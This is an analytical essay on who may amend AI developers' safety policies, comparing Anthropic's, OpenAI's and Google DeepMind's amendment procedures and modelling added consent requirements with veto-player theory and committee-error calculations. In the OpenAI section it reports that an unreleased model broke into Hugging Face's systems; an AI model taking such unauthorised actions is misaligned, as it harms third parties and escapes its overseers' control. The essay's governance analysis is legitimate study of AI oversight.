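# Multi-body consent rules for changing AI developers' safety policies

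## Who can change an AI developer's safety policy today

A safety policy, or safety framework, is a document in which an AI developer publishes how it assesses severe risks from its models and what safeguards it will apply. Such risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

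Anthropic built its original policy out of if-then commitments, which require the company to add stricter safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. People writing such commitments have to guess about models that do not exist yet, which is the main legitimate reason to revise the commitments later. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, noted that language models were essentially chat interfaces in 2023 and now browse the web, run code and act on their own over many steps. The company had also found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high.

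The developer is best placed to notice that a rule in its safety policy is outdated, but it also bears the burden of obeying that rule. Suppose a model reaches a threshold that requires a new safeguard, which would delay its release by six months. The developer can comply or rewrite the policy. If it chooses whichever is less burdensome, the policy can never burden it more than amending the policy would. Part of the burden of amending is reputational and may be large. The rest is procedural and depends on whom the developer has to tell, hear or persuade.

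In two small amendments to its safety policy, Anthropic was both the party bound by a rule and the party that judged the rule too strict. Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of policy updates that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days past a three-month deadline. The next version of the policy, in October 2024, lengthened the interval to six months, on the ground that the shorter one led to rushed and worse testing. In May 2025, the same month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard (an ASL, or AI Safety Level, is a package of safeguards). It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological threat came mostly from large numbers of users getting around safeguards. Both changes may well have been justified.

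Another body can take part in such a judgement in four ways, which differ considerably in strength. The examples below come from OpenAI and Anthropic. At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) of financially disinterested trustees elects a majority of the directors.

- Notice: the body learns of a decision and has no part in it. Anthropic's executives send the trustees each Risk Report, the company's periodic assessment of its models' dangers, after they have approved it.
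- Consultation: the decider has to hear the body first and may then disregard it. Anthropic's Board consults the trustees before it changes the safety policy.
- Consent: the decision takes effect only if the body approves, so silence blocks it. Anthropic needs the trustees' approval for its choice of external reviewers.
- Veto: the body can stop the decision. Anyone whose consent is necessary has a veto, but a veto can also exist without a consent requirement, in which case the decision goes ahead unless the holder steps in. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release.

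A consent rule for a safety policy is a rule that a change takes effect only if each named body approves it.

### Anthropic's version 3.4

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, five of them between February and July 2026. The newest is version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's policy page (2026), updated on 2 December, listed no later version.

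Under Anthropic's amendment clause, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes, and the Board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT". Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log, so the public may get no advance notice. The clause gives other employees no role. It sets no minimum period for consulting the trustees and doesn't require the Board to answer their objections. Trustees also can't propose changes themselves, so one who wanted a stricter rule would first have to persuade the CEO and the RSO.

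Elsewhere in the same document the trustees have more power than this, and sometimes less.

| Decision under version 3.4 | Who decides | Part of the LTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the policy | Board, on a proposal from the CEO and RSO | Consultation |
| Approving an ordinary Risk Report | CEO and RSO | Notice afterwards |
| Approving a Risk Report that leans heavily on comparison with competitors' risk | Board and LTBT | Consent |
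| Choosing external reviewers | Anthropic, after consulting the Board | Consent |
| Ordering an external review of a Risk Report | LTBT, on request | Can require one by itself |

Anthropic's policy distinguishes between consulting the trustees and needing their approval. When choosing reviewers, Anthropic undertakes to "consult with the Board and obtain the approval of the LTBT". Version 3.0, from February 2026, said Anthropic would pick reviewers "in consultation with the Board and LTBT", and version 3.2 added the requirement for the trustees' approval about nine weeks later. The amendment clause reads the same in 3.0 and 3.4, so its phrase "in consultation with" should not be read as requiring the trustees' agreement.

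The other consent requirement concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own systems add relatively little danger given the danger that other developers' systems pose anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Requiring a second approval makes sense because, although the argument is sometimes correct, any developer in a race, even a reckless one, can make it at any time.

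Both of these powers depend on the policy text, which the Board can change after consulting the trustees. An amendment can also change when a power applies without changing the power itself. Anthropic must complete a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches that threshold, roughly, when AI doubles the pace of AI progress or could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost. Anthropic reworded the threshold in version 3.1 and again in version 3.4. The July wording excludes cases where AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but the overall pace holds steady or slows. A narrower threshold means fewer compulsory reviews, although the trustees can still request one.

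The rewording did not put the threshold out of reach for long. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that five days later Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected rather than the ones it had. This is some evidence against the most cynical reading of the July change. Even so, the company under review could revise a definition on which outside review depends, and those who approve the reviewers were entitled only to a hearing.

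### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has its own safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, and a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May and described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI uses the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go beyond what the law requires, which are the commitments it can most freely withdraw.

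Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends safeguards for each deployment. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the SSC oversees these decisions. In the terms above, the advisory group has a consultative role and the leadership decides. This process covers safeguards for particular models. If changes to the framework itself follow the same process, the SSC's power over them depends on what "oversight" includes. The power to halt a release does not clearly include the power to reject a new version of the framework. Without that second power, the SSC could stop far fewer releases for breaching the policy once someone else had loosened it.

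OpenAI's revisions show how closely changes to a safety policy can follow events outside the company. Fortune (2025) reported that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's framework made it possible to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had earlier ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". The article described safety experts as split, with several praising the company for publishing the update at all.

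Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was redrafting the framework again, this time because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another upcoming system may have reached the critical level for cyberattack capability. OpenAI presented the new measures as a tightening, which is probably fair, and it had put its largest planned training run of one kind on hold. But it was also rewriting the thresholds just as they began to constrain it, which is when it matters most who else has to agree.

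Google DeepMind also revises its Frontier Safety Framework publicly. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its critical capability levels (the thresholds at which a model needs the most rigorous safeguards) and described its risk assessments in more detail. In April 2026 it issued version 3.1, which added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. Announcements like these only notify outsiders of changes.

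### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

The most disputed amendment so far is Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 2.2 (2025) had opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This implied that Anthropic would pause, alone if necessary, when it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0 removed that language. It separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declined to follow those recommendations on its own.

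Anthropic changed or dropped several other commitments along with the pause. Williams and Freund explain that its commitment to security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to produce an "affirmative case", an argument that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The old policy started with strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals did not match them. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

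Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that ambiguous test results had weakened the public case for acting together, that the US federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that a single company might be unable to implement the highest safeguards. It cited the research institute RAND, which had judged the top level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose. Williams and Freund report another argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold,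 because doing so could trigger a pause.

Williams and Freund object that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that breaking an explicit promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and that a report conceding high risk but justifying deployment anyway will not draw the same reaction. They worry that other companies will treat the change as permission to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent. They also find Anthropic's advocacy for regulation weaker than it should be by the company's own reasoning, and note that the company still largely sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

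Their overall verdict is still fairly favourable. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company would not follow. The old commitment also had an escape clause in a footnote. At first the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", but from the second version on, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

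The escape clause seems a weaker defence than it first appears. To use it, Anthropic would have had to point to a particular competitor, and it had promised in that case to invest significantly in pressing the US government for regulation. Those conditions still constrained Anthropic, and version 3.0 removed them along with the promise that the clause qualified.

Version 3.0 also tightened the policy in some ways. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added Risk Reports every three to six months, external review in some cases, and a requirement that the trustees approve reports that depend on marginal risk. Anyone with a vote on the whole package would have had to weigh these additions against the lost commitment, or ask for the additions without the loss.

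Anthropic can still pause. Version 3.1 made explicit that it may do so whenever it sees fit, and version 3.4 continues to require a delay in narrower situations, such as when the company has a highly capable model and a clear lead over all competitors. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company held back the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up. Whether a pause is required or discretionary matters when someone wants to end it.

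The reasoning behind version 3.0 closely resembles the marginal risk argument that one developer's restraint achieves little, or even does harm, while others press on. The trustees must approve a single Risk Report that relies on that argument, but the Board only has to consult them before using it to rewrite the entire policy. The trustees might have gladly approved version 3.0, in which case a consent rule would have made no difference to it. Which amendments would turn out differently if a second or third body had to agree, and would those be the right ones?

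## How veto-player theory predicts which changes pass

Veto-player theory, from political science, predicts which changes can pass when several people or bodies must agree. George Tsebelis developed it to compare how easily systems of government as different as presidential systems and coalition governments can change policy. He set out the main results in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) and expanded them in his book *Veto Players* (2002).

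A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. In the theory, each veto player has an ideal point, the policy it most wants, and prefers policies closer to that point. The winset of the status quo is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to it. If the winset is empty, nothing can change, and if it is small, usually only small changes can pass. Its size depends on the number of veto players, their congruence (how similar their preferences are) and the cohesion of each collective body (how similar its own members' preferences are).

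The theory is neutral on whether change is good or bad. People should want rules that protect the status quo if they like it, and rules that make it easier to change if they don't. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls this point trivial but is surprised by how often people ignore it. Adding a veto over a safety policy protects whatever text is in force when the veto starts, including its mistakes.

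### Three bodies on one line

Suppose a safety policy's strictness ranges from 0 to 10, and the existing policy is at 9. The developer's board prefers 4, an independent trust 6 and an outside evaluator 8, so all three want a less strict policy. Each accepts only proposals that are closer to its ideal than 9 is. If they fail to agree, the policy stays at 9, so the status quo is also the reversion point, though a different rule could set the reversion point elsewhere.

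The evaluator's ideal is 1 away from the existing policy, so it accepts anything between 7 and 9. The trust's ideal is 3 away, so it accepts anything between 3 and 9. The board accepts anything below 9. The board is also the agenda setter, which means it makes one proposal that the others can only accept or reject.

| Whose consent the change needs | Policies they all prefer to 9 | What the board gets |
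|---|---|---|
| Board | 0 to 9 | 4 |
| Board and trust | 3 to 9 | 4 |
| Board, trust and evaluator | 7 to 9 | 7 |

Strictly, the evaluator is indifferent between 7 and 9, so the board would have to offer a hair more than 7.

In the second row, the trust has a real veto and is noticeably stricter than the board, but the board still gets exactly what it wants because the trust's ideal is closer to 4 than to 9. The trust's veto would affect the result only if its ideal were above 6.5, halfway between the board's ideal and the existing policy. So giving a veto to trustees who are stricter than the board could make no difference to this amendment.

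The evaluator's veto matters, but how much depends on the existing policy. If that policy were at 10, the evaluator would accept anything above 6, and the board would get 6 rather than 7. A stricter existing policy would therefore lead to a looser new one, because the evaluator would be more eager to replace it.

The outcome also depends on who makes the proposal. If the evaluator proposed, it would get its own ideal of 8, since the board and the trust both prefer 8 to 9. Tsebelis finds the same proposer's advantage in American lawmaking, where Congress writes the bills and the president can usually only sign or veto them. He concludes that Congress has more control over legislation than the president, although people call the system presidential. If Anthropic gave its trustees a veto but no right to propose changes, they could only choose between someone else's draft and the existing text.

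If the existing policy is at 7, the board accepts only policies between 1 and 7, and the evaluator accepts only policies between 7 and 9. These ranges overlap only at 7, so no change passes, whoever proposes it. Nor can the bodies change any other policy between 4 and 8, because a looser policy makes the evaluator worse off and a stricter one makes the board worse off. This range of unchangeable policies is called the core. Without the evaluator, the core would run only from 4 to 6, and the board could get the trust to agree to a move from 7 to 5.

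A policy in the core can't be tightened either. If the policy were at 5, the trust and the evaluator would both want it stricter, but the board would refuse.

These predictions assume that a body will approve any proposal that leaves it even slightly better off. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, disputes this, noting that opposition parties often refuse deals that would move policy their way because voters would credit the government. He describes the effect with a "sacrifice ratio", which is the greatest distance from its ideal that a body will accept in a new policy, divided by the distance between its ideal and the status quo. The standard theory sets this ratio at one.

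Suppose the ratio is 0.6 for both the trust and the evaluator, and the existing policy is at 9 again. The evaluator now rejects anything below 7.4, and the trust rejects anything below 4.2. Even the trust's veto therefore has a small effect. An evaluator might behave like this if it expected public blame for approving a looser policy.

The ratio can also be above one. Ganghof suggests that small coalition parties accept some policy losses because they want to stay in government, and an evaluator that wanted to keep the developer's business might do the same. With a ratio of 1.5, the evaluator would let the board loosen the policy from 7 to 6.5, a change it dislikes and would block under the standard theory.

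### Why another veto never makes change easier

Tsebelis shows that adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it. Let *W* be the current winset, the set of policies that all existing veto players prefer to the status quo, and let *V* be the set that the new player prefers to the status quo. A policy must now belong to both sets, so the new winset is *W* ∩ *V*, which contains nothing outside *W*. It is smaller than *W* if the new player rejects any policy in *W*, and otherwise the same. This is true for any number of policy dimensions, provided that adding the player does not change what the others want.

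Adding a veto player leaves the set of changes that can pass unchanged if the existing veto players already block everything the newcomer would block. This is called absorption. In the example, if the board and the evaluator both have vetoes, the trust's veto blocks nothing more. Tsebelis proves the general rule by contradiction, but the reasoning is simple when positions lie on a line. A body prefers a proposal to the status quo if its ideal is on the proposal's side of the midpoint between the two. If the board and the evaluator are both on that side, so is the trust, because it lies between them.

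A rule that names three bodies may therefore constrain the developer no more than a rule that names two. Which body is redundant can change as their members change. In France, the government needed the president's signature to issue certain decrees, called ordinances. This requirement hardly mattered when the president belonged to the parliamentary majority, but it mattered a great deal when the Socialist president François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority and refused to sign.

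However, the president's veto covered ordinances but not ordinary bills, so the majority introduced the same measures in parliament as bills. In *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, a chapter of a later book, Tsebelis gives the general rule that adding a required approval never shrinks the core and adding an alternative route never expands it. A developer might have an alternative route if it could reinterpret a threshold or move a commitment into a document that the consent rule did not cover.

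Requiring more approvals can make a measure only slightly harder to pass. Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs*, counted the coalitions of governments able to pass a measure in the European Union's Council of Ministers when the Union had 15 members. Of 32,768 possible coalitions, 2,549 had enough weighted votes. Also requiring a majority of the member states and 62% of the population cut this only to 2,513, because nearly every coalition that met the hardest requirement also met the others.

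In a European Union of 25 members, a proposal to drop the weighted-vote requirement would have raised the share of winning coalitions from 3.6% to about 22%. These figures ignore governments' preferences and treat every coalition as equally likely, a weakness Tsebelis admits. They still suggest asking which approval is hardest to get before counting how many approvals are required.

It can be hard to tell in advance whether a body's veto will be redundant. Tsebelis expects a court's veto usually to be redundant, or "absorbed", when the parties in power appoint the judges, since those parties will choose people whose views they know. Ganghof replies that the parties may know only the judges' goals, and people who share goals can still disagree about policy. In Germany, for example, parties and constitutional judges both believed in taxing different kinds of income equally. But the parties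 also had to worry about budgets and elections, so they nearly always favoured unequal taxes. The judges did not face those pressures, and their court became a major obstacle to the parties' tax policies. Likewise, a board and its trustees might both want AI to be safe but disagree about a particular safeguard if only the board has to worry about revenue.

### Two dimensions

Safety policies cover more than one subject, which makes trades possible. Suppose one number measures how strict the safeguards are and another measures openness (how much the developer discloses to outsiders). The existing policy has strictness 7 and openness 3. The board wants strictness 4 and openness 3, and the trust wants strictness 8 and openness 7. Each prefers policies closer to its ideal, measured by straight-line distance.

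| Policy (strictness, openness) | Distance from board's ideal | Distance from trust's ideal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy (7, 3) | 3.0 | 4.1 | |
| Looser safeguards only (5, 3) | 1.0 | 5.0 | Trust blocks |
| More openness only (7, 5) | 3.6 | 2.2 | Board blocks |
| Both changes (5, 5) | 2.2 | 3.6 | Passes |

The two changes pass only as a package. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy was a similar mix, and trustees with a veto might have rejected the end of the pause commitment by itself but accepted the whole text. A consent rule should therefore specify whether the bodies vote on the whole text or on each provision. Separate votes prevent a developer from winning approval for a looser safeguard by adding an unrelated concession, but they also prevent trades that everyone would prefer.

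Absorption is less common in two dimensions. A new body is absorbed only if its ideal point lies within the area formed by joining the existing veto players' ideal points, and with only two players this area is the line between them. Suppose an evaluator wants strictness 6 and openness 1, perhaps because it fears detailed disclosures would help attackers. It would block the package in the table because the extra openness takes the policy further from what it wants. If strictness were the only dimension, its veto would be redundant, because its ideal point would lie between those of the board and the trust.

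These results also depend on how much each body cares about each subject. The theory usually assumes that bodies give all subjects equal weight and make no side payments. Ganghof notes that without such assumptions it would support almost no general claims about the number of veto players, since even a large number of them could easily agree if they cared about different things. For example, trustees who cared mainly about openness might give up a lot of strictness to get it.

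### Votes inside a body

Boards and trusts usually decide by vote, so the effect of a consent rule also depends on how many of a body's members must approve. Suppose the trust has five members, whose ideal policies are at 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 on the original strictness line. The existing policy is again at 9, and a change needs the consent of both the board and the trust.

If three of the five trustees must approve, the board can get its ideal of 4 with the votes of the trustees at 3, 5 and 6. If four must approve, it also needs the trustee at 8, who accepts nothing below 7. If all five must approve, nothing passes, because the trustee at 9 is content with the existing policy. Raising the trust's threshold from three votes to four therefore has the same effect on this amendment as adding the outside evaluator.

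The chapter on constitutional rigidity gives a similar result for a legislature whose seven members have ideals at 1 to 7. If five members must approve a change, the legislature cannot move any policy that lies between 3 and 5. If six must approve, this range, the core, widens to between 2 and 6.

Empty seats and absences can also raise the share of present members who must agree, even if the rule stays the same. If a rule requires a majority of all members, not just of those voting, an absence has the same effect as a no vote. Tsebelis calculates that with a third of the members away, a measure needs three quarters of those present, and with half away, it needs all of them. Under this rule, a five-seat trust with two vacancies would need all three remaining trustees to agree. The trust could then be very strict or very permissive, depending on who had left.

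With two or more policy dimensions, a body that decides by simple majority usually has no core, meaning that for any policy, some majority prefers another. A board looking for votes can therefore try different combinations of members. Tsebelis gives a limit on the policies a majority might accept. If *d* is the distance from the status quo to the centre of the body's opinion, a single person at that centre would accept only policies less than *d* from it. A majority of the body might accept policies up to *d* + 2*r* from the centre, where *r* is the radius of a central region called the yolk. The yolk is usually small, but a larger one makes change easier.

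Under majority rule, a less cohesive body tends to make change easier, so small changes may pass even when the bodies would be deadlocked if each were one person. Under a supermajority rule, a less cohesive body tends to make change harder, because a proposal has to satisfy members further from the centre, which is more difficult when they are far apart.

### Evidence from parliaments

The best-known test of the theory is *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (Tsebelis, 1999), which studied labour laws in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Tsebelis used an International Labour Organization database and an encyclopedia of labour law to count the significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions that each government produced. For most purposes, he treated the parties in government as the veto players. Governments whose parties were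 ideologically further apart produced fewer significant laws, as the theory predicts. Governments that lasted longer, or that differed more from their predecessors, produced more.

The effect was modest. Ganghof calculates that the most ideologically diverse government produced about one law fewer, on average, than a single-party government. Four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, drove much of the result, which would not be statistically significant without them. Three of the four had also been in office very long, so they had more time to pass laws. Tsebelis reports that the relationship remained significant when he controlled for how long governments lasted, but this doesn't remove its dependence on a few cases.

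Ganghof's more basic objection is that researchers cannot observe preferences directly. They often have to infer them from behaviour, and the explanation becomes circular if this is the behaviour they want to explain. The labour study avoided this by using experts' ratings of parties on a general left-right scale, but these ratings did not change over time and were only loosely related to the details of labour law. Ganghof suspects that if the test had failed, people would have blamed the ratings rather than the theory. He doubts that a test can support a theory it could not have refuted, and thinks veto-player theory may be better treated as a framework than as a testable theory.

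Preferences can also change when circumstances do. After the United States cut taxes on companies and high earners in 1986, the Labour governments of Australia and New Zealand made large cuts as well. Tsebelis saw this as evidence that a single-party government can adapt quickly to a shock. Ganghof argues that left-wing parties wanted such cuts because the American reform changed what finance ministers believed high tax rates would do. If the shock also changed the views of the other veto players, their number might hardly have mattered. In Australia, the cuts passed even though the Senate could have blocked them. A serious AI incident might similarly lead a board and its trustees to agree on an amendment that would have divided them a month earlier.

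Angelova, Bäck and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (2017). It covered about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 countries over roughly twenty years, drawn mostly from the Economist Intelligence Unit's country reports. They estimated the parties' positions from election manifestos, which allowed those positions to change over time. They found no support for the theory across all types of government, but ideological distance did reduce reform in minimal winning cabinets, meaning coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left.

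This is fairly encouraging for applying the theory to consent rules. In a minimal winning cabinet, the agreement of every party is necessary and sufficient to pass a reform. A larger coalition may be able to pass one without one party's votes, and a minority government also needs votes from outside. A well-written consent rule would make each named body's agreement necessary in much the same way. But the study counted the reforms governments introduced, so it cannot show whether vetoes stopped the right reforms.

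Researchers also disagree about whom to count as a veto player. Ganghof notes that published indices include anywhere from two to ten types of veto player and rank countries quite differently. With so many indices available, a researcher can probably find one that fits whatever they want to explain. In one study of pension reform, the British government made concessions even though it seemed strong enough to ignore its opponents. The researcher then divided the executive into several veto players so that the theory could still explain the concessions.

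Tsebelis uses a fixed procedure to count veto players. He first lists the institutions whose agreement is necessary, then replaces any institution that has a stable majority with the parties in that majority, and finally removes any player whose veto blocks nothing that the others wouldn't already block. He generally counts every party in a coalition, even one whose votes the government does not need, because ignoring a partner is politically damaging. Critics of that choice can cite Angelova and colleagues, who found no such effect in oversized coalitions.

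Veto players should be easier to count in a company than in a political system, since the consent rule names the bodies. Finding out what they want would probably be harder. Trustees, unlike political parties, do not publish manifestos, and if a board consults them privately, outsiders may never learn which proposals it dropped because the trustees objected.

The theory has a stronger defence in studies of how policies persist. Tsebelis predicts that countries with many veto players will keep whatever they started with, whereas if many veto players simply caused bad policy, these countries should all tend to have large debts or high inflation. He cites two studies that found the pattern he predicts. One found that countries with many veto players continued in the same direction, with high deficits in heavily indebted Italy and low ones in Switzerland. The other found that federal systems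 tended to preserve low inflation in rich countries and high inflation in developing ones.

Vetoes do not always last. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) studied institutions such as upper houses with an absolute veto. Denmark, Finland and Sweden abolished theirs, while Australia and Germany kept them. They found that countries were more likely to weaken or abolish restrictive veto institutions whose membership did not consistently resemble that of the other veto players. Long-lasting vetoes may therefore disproportionately be ones that seldom blocked changes the other veto players wanted.

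## What each added veto does to needed changes and to capture

Veto-player theory predicts which changes pass when each body knows what it wants. But trustees and directors may mistakenly approve a change that undermines their own goals, or reject one they would have welcomed had they understood it better. Someone with a stake in the result may also sway them with money, jobs or pressure.

### Bodies as fallible judges

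Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analysed organisations whose members share the same goals but sometimes reject good projects and approve bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, one member's approval is enough, and a committee can set any requirement in between. A consent rule works like a hierarchy, because every named body has to approve.

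Suppose each body approves a needed change to a safety policy with probability 0.8 and a harmful one with probability 0.4, and the bodies judge independently. A needed change may loosen the policy, for example by dropping an obsolete test, and a harmful one may tighten it by adding a badly designed test. If every body must approve, the probabilities multiply. If any two of three are enough, a change that each body approves with probability *p* passes with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

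| Rule | Needed changes that pass | Harmful changes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One body approves | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Two bodies, both must approve | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Three bodies, all must approve | 0.512 | 0.064 |
| Any two of three | 0.896 | 0.352 |
| Any one of three | 0.992 | 0.784 |

Each added veto stops a fifth of the needed changes that would otherwise have passed and three fifths of the harmful ones. This is a fairly good filter, but with three vetoes nearly half of all needed changes fail. A two-of-three rule passes more needed changes and stops more harmful ones than a single body does, although it stops far fewer harmful changes than two or three vetoes would. It gives nobody a veto, since any two bodies can overrule the third.

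Which rule is best depends on the proposals. Sah and Stiglitz summarise them in one number, β, the share of proposals that are harmful times the harm from passing one, divided by the share that are needed times the benefit from passing one. A rule's value is proportional to the fraction of needed changes it passes minus β times the fraction of harmful changes it passes. With the probabilities above, two-of-three is the best rule for three bodies when β is between about 0.22 and 1.33. Below that range, one approval should be enough. Above it, all three should have to approve until β reaches 8, beyond which it would be better to reject every change.

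If a fifth of proposals are harmful and a harmful change does as much harm as a needed one does good, β is 0.25 and two-of-three is best. If a harmful change does ten times as much harm, β is 2.5 and the developer should require all three consents. The best argument for vetoes over safety policies is probably that wrongly dropping a safeguard could be catastrophic, but so could failing to add one against a new danger. If needed changes also do ten times as much good, β falls back to 0.25.

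People have long disagreed about β, though not by that name. In the *Federalist Papers*, Alexander Hamilton conceded that a president able to stop bad laws could also stop good ones, but thought the veto was still worth having. *Does Separation of Powers Promote Stability and Moderation?* (Stephenson 2013) contrasts this view with that of later critics, who have often considered too little government action the bigger problem.

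Requiring the consent of exactly two bodies is never the single best rule in this example if a third, equally good body is available at no cost. Its results are always a weighted average of the results of requiring two of three bodies (weight one third) and all three (weight two thirds), so one of those rules does at least as well. More generally, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* finds that pure hierarchies and polyarchies usually involve some inefficiency. In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be the more plausible ones. They seem less plausible for decisions where a single wrong approval could do irreversible harm.

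Reviews also take time and money. In a hierarchy, each body reviews only what the previous one approved, which saves work. If half of all proposals are needed, the second body in the example reviews 60% of all proposals and the third reviews 40%, so each proposal takes two reviews on average instead of three. A change that passes still goes through three reviews in a row, which is a drawback if it is urgent.

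### How a veto changes the proposals

So far the mix of proposals has been fixed, but people may write better proposals if they know someone can reject them. Hirsch and Shotts (2015), in *Veto Players and Policy Entrepreneurship*, model a proposer who can win support by investing in a proposal's quality, meaning features that everyone values. For a safety policy, these might be clearer tests or safeguards that cost less to run.

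Suppose a developer's management drafts all changes and wants a strictness of 3, while the board wants 5 and the trust wants 6. In the model, each body values a policy at its quality minus the square of the distance between the policy's strictness and the body's ideal. To produce a unit of quality, management gives up twice what it gains from that unit. When the trust has no veto, the existing policy is at the board's ideal of 5 and has no added quality. Management then proposes a strictness of 4 with a quality of 1, which is just enough for the board to accept.

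If the trust has a veto, it may have kept the existing policy at a strictness of 6. Management must now satisfy the trust, so it proposes a strictness of 4.5 with a quality of 2.25. The board values this proposal at 2, compared with 0 for the policy it would get without the trust's veto. The board therefore gains from the veto, even though the trust wants a stricter policy than the board does.

This depends on management being eager for change and good at drafting. If the burden of adding quality were more than six times the benefit to management, the trust's veto would leave the board worse off, because management would make only a small, low-quality change to a policy the board finds too strict. Hirsch and Shotts also find that vetoes can cause harmful gridlock when everyone is reasonably satisfied with the status quo.

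### When bodies make the same mistakes

The table assumes that bodies make their mistakes independently. If a second body always reaches the same judgement as the first, requiring its consent leaves the pass rates at 0.8 and 0.4, however many such bodies the rule names. This resembles absorption, but here the extra veto is redundant because the bodies make the same mistakes, even if they would disagree about policy when fully informed.

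Partial correlation is more realistic. Suppose that all the bodies share one judgement half the time, perhaps because they rely on the same test results, and otherwise judge independently. With two required consents, 0.72 of needed changes and 0.28 of harmful ones pass. With three, the shares are 0.656 and 0.232. The third veto stops only about a sixth of the harmful changes that the first two bodies approve, compared with three fifths if the bodies always judged independently. Adding more bodies could not bring the share of harmful changes that pass below 0.2.

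A less skilled body can therefore be more useful than an expert one that shares the board's errors. Suppose a body approves needed changes with probability 0.7 and harmful ones with probability 0.5, but judges independently of the board. If both must consent, 0.56 of needed changes and 0.2 of harmful ones pass. This is better than the board alone if β is above 1.2, whereas adding an exact copy of the board never helps.

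### Strategic voting under unanimity

Requiring everyone's consent can also change how each body uses its own evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed this for juries. If a jury must be unanimous to convict, a juror's vote matters only when all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that the others must then have seen strong evidence of guilt, and so vote to convict as well. If every juror reasons like this, a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it appears. The paper found that a unanimity rule can produce a high probability of both wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal, and that a larger jury may be more likely than a smaller one to convict an innocent person.

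The same reasoning applies to a rule requiring three consents. A body that doubts a change knows its refusal changes the outcome only if the other two approve. If they vote on their own evidence, each approval doubles the odds that the change is needed, since bodies approve needed changes twice as often as harmful ones. The body's own doubts divide the odds by three. The two approvals and the doubts together raise the odds by a third, so the body may do better to approve.

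Suppose a third of proposals are harmful and blocking a needed change is as bad as passing a harmful one, so that β is 0.5. In the equilibrium where all three bodies behave alike, each approves about 58% of the changes it doubts. Needed changes then pass with probability 0.77 and harmful ones with probability 0.42. The three bodies therefore block slightly more needed changes and pass slightly more harmful ones than one body deciding alone would.

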